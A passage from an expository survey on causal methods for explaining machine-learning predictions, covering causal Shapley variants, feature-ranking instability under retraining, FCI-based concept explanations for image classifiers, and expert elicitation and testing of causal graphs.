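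The correction requires a known causal graph and assumes that there are no hidden confounders. Martin and Haufe concede that finding a valid graph often takes expert knowledge and that the assumption about confounders is typically an oversimplification. Each variable must also keep the same meaning throughout the data, so the method can't be used on the pixels of an image. The software has to fit two models for every feature in every combination of the others, so the computation grows very quickly with the number of features.

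### What each variant needs to know

The equations for the breakfast example are simple enough to work out all the scores for one patient. The table shows the scores for the patient with a reading of 130 and 110 g of carbohydrate, using the best possible predictor. His predicted probability is almost zero, 15 points below the average. do-Shapley works like causal Shapley values but divides up the real outcome instead of the model's output.

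| Method | Causal knowledge it needs | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal averaging | Only that inputs cause the output | −24 | +9 |
| Conditional averaging | None | −9 | −6 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | The causal order of the features, or part of it | 0 | −15 |
| Causal Shapley | The graph of the features | −19 | +4 |
| do-Shapley | The graph of the features and the outcome | 0 | 0 |
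| cc-Shapley | The same, with no hidden confounders | 0 | −6 |

All six rows describe the same patient and the same prediction. They differ because they were computed to answer different questions, and a reader cannot tell which question applies from a chart labeled only "importance".

Causal Shapley values give breakfast a negative score. This is correct as a claim about the model, because entering a larger breakfast into the software, with the reading unchanged, lowers the predicted probability. The score becomes false when somebody interprets it as a claim about diabetes, so Martin and Haufe are too harsh when they call the score itself false.

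do-Shapley gives zero to both features, which is also correct. Neither eating breakfast nor changing a glucose reading gives anyone diabetes, and do-Shapley counts only effects on the real outcome. The result is useless for finding out which test is informative, but it is the only row in the table that one could read as being about arrows into diabetes.

cc-Shapley is somewhere in between. It intervenes on the other features but only observes the feature that it scores, so glucose gets a score because diabetes raises it. Even with the graph in hand, then, a cc-Shapley score does not show that a feature is a cause. The scores also no longer add up. They come to −6 points in total, while the prediction is 15 points below the average. Martin and Haufe accept this because treating all features alike is what gave breakfast its score in the first place.

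Asymmetric Shapley values seem to work well in this example, since they give glucose all the credit and breakfast none, and they need less causal knowledge than the other methods. According to Ng and colleagues, they can work with partial causal information, whereas causal Shapley values require the complete graph. But Martin and Haufe found that they handle mediators inconsistently. A feature X gets some credit if it affects the outcome through a mediator M, but none if the outcome affects X through M, even though X may be just as useful for prediction in that case.

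Ng and colleagues try to do without an expert by having an algorithm learn the graph from the data. They then multiply each feature's score by an estimate of its causal strength. The resulting scores are only as reliable as the learned graph, so a physician who wants to check them has to check the graph first.

### Correlated features and retraining

Everything so far concerned a single model. Banks and hospitals retrain their models, and with correlated features the scores can change even when the data do not. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have all of the following properties:

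- It is faithful, meaning that whenever a model gives one feature a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- It is stable, meaning that it is the same ranking for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts one feature above the other in every pair, without ties.

The theorem's one condition, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. The two coins meet this condition because a model that outputs coin 1 and a model that outputs coin 2 fit the data equally well, and marginal averaging ranks the coins in opposite orders for the two models. A complete ranking must put one coin first, say coin 1, and a stable ranking must put the same coin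 first for both models. This ranking is unfaithful to the model that outputs coin 2.

This completes the proof, which Caraker and colleagues also checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. If the models disagree, then unsurprisingly no single ranking can agree with all of them, so how often they disagree is the more interesting question.

Caraker and colleagues argue that the condition is practically unavoidable. The exceptions they list are features with no correlation, training that always produces the same model, and training with a built-in preference for certain features. They say that ranking a correlated pair is literally a coin flip. But their argument for equal odds holds only if the two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the data looking the same. Income and debt-to-income ratio, their example of a real pair, are strongly correlated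 in lending data but not interchangeable. If one of them predicts defaults better, most retrained models may well rank it first.

On a breast cancer dataset, two training runs ranked a pair of correlated features in opposite orders 48% of the time. A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their scores, which reduces the rate of reversals to below 1%. Interchangeable features then tie, so the ranking is no longer complete.

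A certificate that covers one frozen version of a model can include a faithful ranking of that version's features, even if retraining would change the ranking. A lender that retrains every month would then need a new certificate every month. A ranking that changes with the random seed can't be a fact about borrowers, since every training run used the same borrowers. Averaging the rankings across runs does not fix this, because a stable ranking shows which features the models tend to use, and those may be effects of the outcome or stand-ins for its causes.

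### Estimating the effects directly

FADO, the system that Flaxman and colleagues built, gives up on explaining a model altogether. It takes a table of data, with one column marked as the outcome, and estimates for every other column how much the outcome would change if somebody intervened on it. The effect it estimates is

[ average outcome after do(X = +1) − average outcome after do(X = −1) ] / standard deviation of the outcome

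where each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A feature's effect here is an average over the whole population. FADO never sees a bank's model, so two banks with the same records and opposite lending rules would get the same answer from it. It cannot say why either of them refused a particular applicant.

FADO is a transformer trained on simulated data. Flaxman and colleagues wrote 11 families of causal models, some linear, some curved and some with hidden confounders. At each of 150,000 training steps, they drew new models at random and generated a table from each. Because they knew the equations behind every table, they could calculate the true effect of every feature and train FADO to predict these effects from the table alone.

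They then compared it with SHAP on five small causal graphs, using 50 simulated datasets for each. X and M are features, Y is the outcome, Z is an observed confounder, and C is a collider.

| Causal graph | Feature | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Z → X and Z → Y | X | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| X → M → Y | X | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| X → M → Y | M | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
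| Y → X | X | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| X → C ← Y | C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The SHAP score of X is 0.52 whether X causes the outcome or the outcome causes X. In the mediator graph, X has a large effect on the outcome but a score of only 0.08, because the predictor also takes M as an input and X adds little to the prediction once M is known. Both results are expected, because SHAP measures which features the predictor relies on, and a predictor can rely on an effect as well as on a cause.

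FADO correctly estimates zero effect for every feature that has none and identifies the real causes, though it often estimates their effects at about half the true size. On new simulated data from the linear family, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, and 0.74 when a hidden confounder affected three of the variables. Using each feature's correlation with the outcome as the estimate gave 0.62 and 0.60, respectively.

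A table of observations can yield causal effects only under assumptions, and FADO gets its assumptions from the simulations. In some families of causal models, the direction of an arrow affects the shape of the data in ways that FADO learns to recognise. In others, such as linear models with bell-shaped noise, opposite arrows can produce exactly the same data. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the ideal version of FADO then returns an average over all the causal models that fit, weighted by how common each was in training. If a drug helps in half of those models and does nothing in the other half, the estimate will be half the benefit, which is wrong in every one of them.

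The uncertainty estimates don't adequately reflect this problem. In linear simulations where the data cannot determine the causal direction, the 95% intervals contained the true effect for only 25% of the real causes. The intervals are still useful for comparing features, since those with wider intervals tended to have larger errors.

Results on real data were mixed. Across 124 randomised trials, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects of the treatments, while a system built for that task reached 0.96. In a marketing experiment that sent e-mails to a random selection of customers, the e-mail had an effect of 0.22 on visits to the website. Flaxman and colleagues added a decoy column to the data. The decoy was a noisy copy of the outcome, so it had no effect on the outcome, and anyone who knew where the columns came from would have ruled it out as a cause. FADO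 estimated an effect of 1.03 for the decoy and −0.01 for the e-mail.

Such knowledge matters most when a confounder is missing from the data. In another set of simulations, Flaxman and colleagues gave do-Shapley the true causal model, while FADO again had only the table. On linear data without hidden confounders, FADO did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.99 compared with 0.95 for do-Shapley. With a hidden confounder, FADO's correlation fell to 0.80, while do-Shapley's was 0.94.

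## Hidden confounding when explanations use human concepts

A bank's model takes in incomes and debts, which are concepts a credit analyst also uses. A network that reads chest X-rays takes in pixels, but an explanation that a radiologist can check has to use the radiologist's concepts, such as fluid in the lung. This brings back the problem of hidden confounding, which direct access to the inputs had solved.

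### Why nobody can type in a concept

Anyone with the software can set a pixel to any value and run the network again. Nothing else changes, and the output depends only on the pixels, so no hidden common cause can distort the result.

The network has no separate input for fluid, so an analyst who wants to know whether fluid affects the output usually has to compare outputs for images with and without it. Those images differ in other ways too. Suppose patients with a lot of fluid are often too ill to stand, so hospitals X-ray them in bed. If the network has learned to give higher outputs for images taken in bed, its outputs will tend to be higher for images with fluid, even if the fluid itself has no effect.

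An analyst who thought of this could record which patients were in bed and compare like with like. For an analyst who didn't, the severity of the illness is a hidden confounder, because it leads both to the fluid and, through the bed, to the prediction. (Not every omission does this harm. A missing concept that is only an effect of fluid is a mediator, and leaving it out just makes the explanation less detailed.)

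Researchers can sometimes edit a concept directly. In one case, they compared the same skin photographs with and without violet markings and found that the markings affected how likely a commercial tool was to diagnose cancer. In another, Google's image-recognition software labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun, then as a monocular after someone crudely recoloured the hand beige. Removing the fluid from an X-ray is much harder, because someone has to redraw part of the lung and then show that nothing else changed.

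### From the disease to the prediction

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, describe both cases and propose a method for when such editing is impossible. The final version appeared in a journal in 2025. They assume this causal graph:

true label → concepts → pixels → prediction

In the causal graph, the true label, such as whether the patient has pneumonia, affects the concepts. The concepts may also affect each other and, together with some noise, they determine the pixels. The graph includes concepts that nobody wrote down.

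Pneumonia can make two findings more common even if the network responds to only one of them. Both findings will then be associated with the prediction. The analyst can remove the misleading association with the unused finding by holding fixed every concept that the network uses, but some of it may remain if one of those concepts was not recorded.

Shapley values can also go wrong when a concept is missing. Sani and colleagues prove this with a general formula, and a smaller example with invented numbers shows how it happens. Suppose the network's score is fluid × cloudiness. Fluid averages 2 and cloudiness averages 3, but they tend to occur together, so their product averages 8 instead of 6. One patient has exactly average fluid. With both concepts on the list and marginal averaging, the Shapley value of fluid is

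½ [ 2 × 3 − 8 ] + ½ [ 2 × cloudiness − 2 × cloudiness ] = −1

If cloudiness is not on the list, the calculation leaves it at the patient's own value throughout, and the score becomes

(2 − 2) × cloudiness = 0

Fluid is a real cause of the network's output, and its score is zero.

This error is less serious than it sounds. The score is zero only for a patient whose fluid is exactly average, and the correct score of −1 would hardly help a physician either. If the network added the two concepts instead of multiplying them, leaving one out would not change the other's score. However, the example assumes that the analyst can vary fluid freely. When the analyst has only a set of annotated images, a missing concept does more damage and can make a concept that the network ignores look important.

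### How FCI looks for hidden causes

Sani and colleagues run an existing algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), on a table with one row per image and columns for the annotated concepts and the network's prediction. An outside auditor needs only the network's predictions, so the method also works on proprietary models.

FCI begins by drawing a line between every pair of variables. It then tests whether each pair is independent, either on their own or with some of the other variables held fixed, and erases the line if they are. If two variables are independent of each other but both keep their lines to a third, the third is a collider and cannot cause either of them. FCI marks this with arrowheads pointing at the collider, then uses further rules to work out the direction of other lines. Sani and colleagues add by hand that the prediction cannot cause anything in the image.

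The result is a graph with several kinds of edge. A small circle at the end of an edge means the data do not determine which mark belongs there.

| Between concept and prediction | What one may say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| concept → prediction | The concept is a cause of the prediction, perhaps through other concepts | How large the effect is |
| concept o→ prediction | The concept may be a cause | Whether a hidden common cause accounts for the whole association |
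| concept ↔ prediction | The concept is not a cause, and a hidden common cause links the two | What the hidden cause is |
| no edge | The concept has no effect except possibly through other listed concepts | Whether it has such an indirect effect |

*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) points out that a correct FCI graph joins two variables with an ordinary arrow when one affects the other, even if they also share a hidden cause. The arrow therefore does not always rule out confounding, and someone who measured the strength of the association and reported it as the concept's effect could be badly wrong.

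### Triangles and horizontal bars

Sani and colleagues tested the method on black-and-white images they had generated themselves, so they knew the right answer. Each image could contain horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. Images with a true label of 1 were more likely to contain bars of either kind. Vertical bars made horizontal bars more likely, and triangles were more likely in images with horizontal bars or circles.

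A neural network detected the shapes, and a weighted sum of its detections predicted the label with 77.89% accuracy. The weights were 1.56 for a horizontal bar, 1.28 for a vertical bar, 0.09 for a circle and 0.07 for a triangle, and the classifier predicted 1 when the total exceeded 1.83. Both bars together exceed this threshold, but a horizontal bar with a circle and a triangle reaches only 1.72. The prediction is therefore 1 exactly when the network detects both bars, and triangles never change it.

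Sani and colleagues then left the horizontal bars out of the list of concepts. Under their settings, the prediction is 1 for about 62% of images with a triangle and about 22% of those without, so any method that looks for associations would rate triangles as important. FCI correctly drew a double-headed edge between triangles and the prediction, and it marked vertical bars as a possible cause.

Having circles on the list made it possible to rule out triangles as a cause of the prediction. Circles make triangles more likely, but the prediction is 1 equally often with and without a circle. If triangles affected the prediction, circles would affect it too, through the triangles. So triangles do not affect the prediction, and the prediction cannot cause triangles to appear in an image. Their association must therefore come from a hidden common cause, which is the horizontal bar missing from the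 list.

If circles had also been missing, no pair of the remaining variables would have been independent, and FCI could have identified triangles only as a possible cause. An auditor therefore needs a concept that affects the suspected concept and has no other connection with the prediction. Such a concept may be hard to find in medicine, because any finding that the disease makes more common will be associated with the output of any reasonably good classifier. The helpful concept would therefore have to be unrelated to the disease.

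A definite arrow from fluid to the prediction requires a different helper variable, usually one that is associated with the prediction and is not an effect of fluid. If that association disappears when fluid is held fixed, it must run through fluid. If fluid and the prediction had a hidden common cause, fluid would be a collider and the association would remain. The simulation had no such variable for vertical bars, so FCI could not establish with certainty that they affected the prediction.

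### Birds and chest X-rays

The two experiments on real images have no known right answer. In the first, Sani and colleagues trained a network to sort photographs of birds into nine groups, such as gulls and sparrows. It classified 86.57% of the test images correctly. The photographs came with 312 yes-or-no annotations, which the researchers merged into 26 attributes. They ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the images and counted how often it identified each attribute as a cause or possible cause of the prediction. It identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape most often.

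This is more informative than a picture with the wing highlighted, which does not show whether the network responds to the wing's shape, pattern or colour. Sani and colleagues conclude from their result that wing colour is not an important determinant. But their coding of wing colour puts blue, yellow and red into a single category, so it could not reveal whether the network uses colour to distinguish blue birds from red ones.

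The second experiment used a public collection of 108,948 chest X-rays. Radiologists had annotated pneumonia in only 120 of them, so Sani and colleagues combined these with 120 control images. The network classified 41 of the 55 test images correctly (74.55%). The concepts were seven findings that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Over 100 resamples, three findings were stable as causes or possible causes: effusion (fluid around the lung), infiltration (a hazy area) and atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), while masses and nodules were not stable.

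Sani and colleagues find it reassuring that the three findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia. That relevance is a reason to think the network is sensible, but weak evidence that the method works, because a physician would have guessed the same three without seeing the network.

The choice of control images is a bigger problem. Sani and colleagues picked images whose reports listed no findings, and took the seven concepts from the same reports. Every control image should therefore have a zero for all seven findings, and any image that shows fluid must be a pneumonia image. A network that ignored fluid and recognised pneumonia from something else would still make predictions strongly associated with fluid. The three stable findings may simply be the most common ones in the 120 pneumonia images, while masses and nodules may have been too rare for the tests to detect.

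FCI's graphs can include special edges for this kind of selection, but Sani and colleagues set them aside as irrelevant to their purposes. Resampling doesn't help, because every resample contains the same kind of controls. As with the asthma entries in the pneumonia records, a zero means only that the finding isn't mentioned in the report.

The stability counts also combine definite and possible causes. In the X-ray experiment, the edges from the three findings were sometimes plain arrows (definite causes) and sometimes had a circle (possible causes). A certificate based on these counts could show only that fluid may affect the prediction, which few people would have doubted.

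### When effects cancel out

FCI treats every independence in the data as the absence of a causal connection. This is the faithfulness assumption, which is unrelated to whether an explanation is faithful to a model. The assumption fails when two effects cancel out. Suppose that triangles raised the prediction, and that circles directly lowered it by just enough to offset the effect of the triangles that accompany them. Circles would again look unrelated to the prediction, and FCI would wrongly rule out triangles as a cause.

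Exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence in nature, but people can arrange it in software. A lender that adjusts its model until men and women have equal approval rates has created this kind of independence between sex and approval, even though the model may still use sex.

Near-cancellation is a more ordinary risk. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, warn that it can arise in modest samples, and they treat the graphs FCI produces as candidate hypotheses. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, notes that finite-sample guarantees often require the relevant associations to be some minimum distance from zero. With 240 images and the 1% significance level that Sani and colleagues used, a simple test on two yes-or-no variables misses any correlation weaker than about 0.17.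 *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) describes violations of faithfulness as common in real datasets.

Blöbaum and colleagues tested how well FCI finds hidden common causes in data where those causes are known. Their measure, the F1 score, is 1 if an algorithm flags every confounded pair and no others, and close to 0 if it misses most of them or raises mostly false alarms. They left out pairs in which one variable also affects the other, because FCI by design cannot flag them. FCI scored 0.21 on simulated data and 0.08 on 14 benchmark datasets with a random 15% of the variables hidden. Their own system, a neural network trained on simulated causal models, scored 0.33 on the simulated data and 0.16 on the benchmarks.

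None of these tests involved explaining a classifier, and Sani and colleagues have the advantage of knowing that the prediction causes none of the concepts. Salgado and colleagues make the same assumption about real outcomes, where it can be false, since diabetes, for example, raises a patient's glucose. Still, FCI is attractive for finding missing concepts because of the double-headed edge, and these scores suggest that this edge is unreliable.

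### Concepts from crowd workers

Sani and colleagues used existing annotations, whereas Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *CHIME*, asked people to supply the concepts. Their system highlights the patches of an image that most influence the network's output. Paid online workers then name what they see in those patches, including the objects and their colours, shapes and parts. In the experiment, 58 workers produced 565 annotations for 275 images, with one worker per image.

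Biswas and colleagues got a causal graph either by applying an algorithm to pairs of concepts or by using a fixed template. In the template, an object affects the network's label both directly and through its colour and shape. They then estimated the strength of each arrow by linear regression. The template omits hidden common causes, so a concept that no worker named can distort the estimates without the graph showing it.

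The experiment tested whether the system could find biases that the researchers had planted. They trained networks on photographs of kitchen utensils in which each class had its own background colour. The system recovered two of the three colours. The five strongest concepts included black for dinner cutlery and yellow for teaspoons. For fish slices, they did not include the planted green, but they did include "guitar keychain" and blue, which the researchers had added as noise.

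It did so with a graph that is wrong about them. In the template, the object causes the colour, but a teaspoon does not make the table yellow. The object and the colour are confounded because somebody chose the photographs so that teaspoons and yellow tables appeared together.

In another test, Biswas and colleagues checked whether the network correctly classified images with the strongest concepts more often than images with the weakest. On average, between 38% and 57% of images passed, depending on the network and how they built the graph. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the workers' concepts are sufficient or that the networks use them.

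### Concepts with a full causal model

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires much more knowledge but gives more specific answers. It needs a structural causal model of the concepts, with an equation for each one, and a program that can redraw an image with chosen concepts changed, so that the classifier can be run on the new version. Everything in the image that is not on the list of concepts goes into a leftover category.

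A test of the method used more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Among people without grey hair whom a classifier had labelled young, grey hair would have been enough to change the label to old in 32% of cases. The figure was 58% for men and 18% for women. FCI could not have produced these figures, because its graphs show whether a concept matters but not how much, and they describe the classifier's general behaviour rather than single decisions.

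The numbers depend on the assumptions that the listed concepts have no hidden common causes and that the leftovers are independent of those concepts. The second assumption is doubtful for faces. The dataset has 40 attributes, of which Bjøru and colleagues used only a few. They mention wrinkles and bags under the eyes as signs of age, and if those are among the leftovers, the leftovers depend on whether the person is young. In the experiment, they used the entire original image as the leftovers, which they admit violates the assumption. They checked by eye that the redrawn faces looked right.

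They also describe what happens when a relevant concept is missing from the list. If two concepts usually occur together in the training images and only one is listed, the redrawing program may learn to change both. The explanation will then attribute the effect of both to the listed concept. Sani and colleagues worry about the same confounding, but here it occurs in the redrawn images, where independence tests won't detect it.

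For young women without makeup whom another classifier had labeled unattractive, Bjøru and colleagues estimate a 41% chance that makeup would have reversed the label. The estimate drops to 35% if they ignore how makeup affects the other concepts. To account for uncertainty in the equations, they also compute the range of estimates over all equations that fit the data, which is 40% to 44%. But every model used to compute that range has the same graph and no hidden confounders, so a narrow range doesn't show whether a concept is missing.

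### What the expert vouches for

| | Sani and colleagues | Biswas and colleagues | Bjøru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the concepts | Researchers, from existing annotations | Online workers | Researchers, from existing annotations |
| What somebody has to vouch for | The annotations are right, and no effects cancel out | The names fit the patches, and the arrows in the graph are right | Every arrow and equation is right, and the leftovers are independent of the concepts |
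| Hidden confounders | Allowed | Assumed absent | Assumed absent |

Radiologists are well placed to confirm an annotation. Two of them can read the same 240 images separately, and anyone can count how often they disagree. Sani and colleagues stress that such experts need to provide input and validation, although their own X-ray labels came from text-mining software. Radiologists are less able to judge whether effects cancel out, because that depends partly on the network's internal workings, which are outside their expertise.

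Asking an expert about arrows between concepts is also reasonable, but the answer can depend on how the data were collected. The graph for the attractiveness classifier has an arrow from gender to smiling. Bjøru and colleagues defend it by arguing that society expects different things of men and women, but concede that it should be removed if the association comes from how the photographs were selected. A psychologist could assess the role of social expectations, but only the people who assembled the dataset could explain how the photographs were selected. In the experiment, the directions of many of the arrows came from a language model.

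Equations are harder still. Bjøru and colleagues had to specify how common each of 16 possible rules is for how grey hair depends on age and gender. They excluded the implausible rules, such as going grey when young but not when old, and fitted the rest to the data. The result implies that about three quarters of people will never have grey hair. That may be true of celebrities in photographs, but a dermatologist would not certify it as a claim about people in general.

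No expert can confirm that a list of concepts is complete, but a radiologist can say what else tends to appear in images that show fluid, such as signs that the patient was lying down. The analyst can then annotate those concepts too. If fluid no longer looks like a cause once one of them is included in the analysis, the original explanation was wrong.

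## How experts build and test the causal graph

Causal Shapley values, cc-Shapley and the redrawn celebrity faces all start from a causal graph that someone has to supply. We can consult a model's source code, but a graph of the causal relationships involved in pneumonia or household savings has to come from people who know the field, from data, or from both.

### Drawing the graph

In *Reflection on modern methods* (2022), Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues describe an online workshop with 20 patients, health professionals, researchers, health-service commissioners and people from industry. One of its three groups drew a causal graph for studying whether written online consultations with English general practices change patients' hospital use.

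In the recommended procedure, the experts first choose the variables without regard to what data exist, and make them specific enough to measure, such as "years of schooling" instead of "education". They then put the variables in order of time, since an effect cannot come before its cause. Next they draw an arrow between every pair and ask which arrows they can remove. They start with every arrow because leaving one out is the stronger claim. An arrow allows a direct effect of any size, while a missing arrow means there is none. Finally, they compare their graph with one that the researchers have drawn from the literature.

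The two-and-a-half-hour workshop ran out of time. The participants mostly named confounders, and the researchers completed the arrows afterwards and circulated the graphs by email. A certificate that described such a graph as "drawn by experts" would slightly overstate the experts' role.

Some projects fix the time order in advance. For *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa*, local experts went through a list of variables and chose the causes of each one only from those earlier in the list. This rules out backward arrows, so the graph cannot contain a loop, and it halves the number of questions. Food security came last, so the experts could not record any effects of hunger on the other variables, though it presumably affects some of them.

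How formal the process needs to be depends on how hard it is for experts to agree on the graph's arrows. In *Urinary tract infections in children*, clinicians found many arrows uncontroversial because one visible event clearly followed another, so a moderated discussion was enough. Harder questions can call for the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. *International Delphi consensus on acute kidney injury* used this method with 49 kidney and intensive-care specialists. *Building causal models in pain research* kept three graphs separate until the end, one from the literature, one from researchers and one from people with chronic pain, so that a dominant group could not decide the result early.

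A certificate should also record what the experts have seen for themselves. Many of the clinicians who supplied the graphs in *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* worked in Australia, which had few cases at the time, and they had little direct experience of treating the disease.

### How far people agree

In the study of online consultations, the expert group and the researchers agreed on 7 of 15 proposed confounders, including the patient's age and income. Only the researchers named another six, such as gender, and only the experts named the remaining two, the patient's command of English and digital literacy. Rodrigues and colleagues put all 15 into the final graph. This is sensible if all 15 really are confounders, but it leaves the disagreement unresolved, and adjusting for a disputed variable that turned out to be a collider would create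 bias.

Two people are less likely to agree on a whole graph than on a single arrow. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews a study in which two research assistants turned the same written statements into graphs. When one drew an arrow, the other drew it too in 77% of cases, but their graphs matched exactly only 51% of the time. If they had agreed on each of ten arrows 77% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, their graphs would have matched exactly only about 7% of the time.

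The assistants were not experts in the subject, so these figures measure how much is lost when someone turns words into arrows. Copying a finished diagram loses almost nothing. For *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), a second person copied 37 published diagrams with 879 arrows, and the copies matched the first person's almost perfectly. This suggests that experts should draw the arrows themselves, or at least check them, instead of leaving an analyst to interpret an interview. But the 2026 review also describes an experiment in which the causal beliefs people listed predicted their choices well, while the graphs they drew did not.

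In *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) asked 22 people about four everyday situations. The participants' graphs fell into a few clusters but varied more as the number of variables grew. Some participants wanted a loop between treatment and recovery, reasoning that treatment speeds up recovery and that patients who recover need less treatment.

One remedy is to ask about two variables at a time, which people find easier. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) proposes collecting such answers from many experts and searching for the graph that fits them best. However, an expert who answers "yes" may have an indirect effect in mind. A physician who says that body weight affects blood glucose may be thinking of an effect that runs entirely through insulin resistance, in which case a direct arrow from weight to glucose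 would be wrong.

Published graphs rarely come with enough information to check any of this. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 graphs from four leading medical journals. For 50 of them, the article gave no evidence for the arrows. Only 11 articles reported involving experts, though others may have consulted them without mentioning it. Thirty-nine analyses departed from the graph. Nineteen did not adjust for all the confounders in the graph, mostly because data were missing, and 23 adjusted for variables that the graph did not call for (a few did both).

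### Why data rarely settle the graph

It would be convenient if the data could decide between the experts. Three variables are enough to show why they usually can't.

Suppose that body weight has a correlation of 0.6 with insulin resistance, that insulin resistance has a correlation of 0.5 with blood glucose, and that weight has a correlation of 0.3 with glucose. These numbers are invented, and we assume that all relationships are linear, with bell-shaped noise. When we hold insulin resistance fixed, the remaining association between weight and glucose is proportional to

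0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0

Weight and glucose vary together, but they are independent among people with the same insulin resistance. Here are four graphs that could link the three variables.

| Graph | Weight and glucose | The same, with resistance held fixed | What a drug that lowers resistance would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight → resistance → glucose | Associated | Independent | Glucose |
| weight ← resistance ← glucose | Associated | Independent | Weight |
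| weight ← resistance → glucose | Associated | Independent | Both |
| weight → resistance ← glucose | Independent | Associated | Neither |

The data rule out the last graph, where resistance is a collider, but can't distinguish between the two chains and the fork. In all three, weight carries information about glucose only through resistance, so that information disappears once we know the resistance. Data from more patients would not help, because each of the three graphs can produce exactly these correlations. But the graphs imply different effects for the drug, which is probably what the physician wants to know about.

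Graphs that imply the same independencies are called equivalent. An algorithm that relies on independencies cannot distinguish them, so it returns the whole class. Where graphs in the class disagree about the direction of an arrow, it draws a line without an arrowhead, much as FCI uses small circles. In *Partial and directional relationships between negative metacognitive beliefs and the big five*, a study of personality and beliefs about worrying, the algorithm produced one graph with all the arrows, and the researchers then computed its equivalence class to find out which of those arrows the data determined.

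A graph with arrows between all three pairs of variables implies no independencies, so it fits any data. There are six such graphs, one for each order of the variables. We can test a graph against data only if it leaves out at least one arrow, which is another reason to ask experts about the missing arrows.

Independencies alone can't distinguish the chains from the fork, so experts need other evidence, such as a trial of the drug or knowledge of physiology. *Bidirectional Associations Between Blood Glucose and Blood Pressure* uses physiology to place weight before insulin resistance and insulin resistance before glucose. Some algorithms can narrow the choice further by assuming, for instance, that the noise is not Gaussian, but then someone has to justify that assumption. Experts don't need to choose a graph if the explanation holds under all three.

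### Testing the independencies

Data can contradict a causal graph even though they cannot prove it. DAGitty, a free program documented in *Graphical Analysis of Structural Causal Models* (Textor, van der Zander and Ankan, 2023), lists the independencies that a graph implies and generates equivalent graphs. The analyst then tests each independence on the data. The graph in the glucose study implied 51 independencies.

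With that many tests, some are likely to fail by chance. At the usual 5% level, a perfect graph would fail between two and three of the 51 on average, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 93%. The problem is worse in practice because no general-purpose test of conditional independence can guarantee its false alarm rate, and that rate tends to rise with the number of variables held fixed (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023, *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*). The number of failures alone is therefore hard to interpret.

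The test compares the expert's graph with random ones of the same shape. The software shuffles the variable names many times, keeping all the arrows in place, and counts how many implied independencies fail each time. The expert's graph passes if no more than 5% of the shuffled graphs do as well. Otherwise, the test rejects it as no better than random.

Before that, the software checks whether the graph could have failed, by counting how many of the shuffled graphs are equivalent to the original. Our chain from weight to glucose has six possible labellings, and two of them have resistance in the middle, so a third of the shuffled graphs are equivalent to the original. That is far above 5%, so the test is uninformative for a chain this short.

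Eulig and colleagues tried the test on three sets of real data for which there is an accepted graph.

| Data | Variables | Arrows | Independencies that failed | Shuffled graphs that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 19 | 8% | 3% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 9 | 50% | Close to 0% |
| Delays in a cloud computing system | 39 | 40 | 22% | Close to 0% |

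All three graphs pass, though each fails more than 5% of its tests and would have been rejected on a simple count of failures. It is a little alarming that the graph for cars passes with half of its predictions wrong. Either the independence tests work badly on these data or the accepted graph has mistakes, and we can't tell which from this result.

Eulig and colleagues also simulated experts who make mistakes. On the real data, the test rejected graphs, on average, once the number of missing, extra or reversed arrows reached half the number of true arrows, which is about ten mistakes for the proteins. They acknowledge that being better than random is a low standard, but add that many graphs failed to meet it. Two of the three discovery algorithms they tried on the protein data did no better than random. A graph that fails the test isn't always wrong, because even some correct graphs failed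 when there were only ten observations.

A graph that passes the test is called "corroborated (but not verified)", meaning that the independences implied by its missing arrows fit the data better than chance would explain. Its arrows may still point the wrong way, because graphs that imply the same independences get identical results. The claim that there are no hidden confounders may also be wrong, because a hidden common cause of two variables already joined by an arrow may not violate any of the implied independences.

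### Checking for contradictions

Another kind of test is to check an algorithm's results for contradictions. If an algorithm finds that weight affects glucose when it also has data on age, it should not find that glucose affects weight when it has data on diet instead. In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) run an algorithm on different subsets of the variables and check whether a single causal model could have produced all the resulting graphs. They prove that the graphs will not contradict each other if the algorithm's assumptions hold and there are enough data, so a contradiction means that an assumption is false or that there are too few data.

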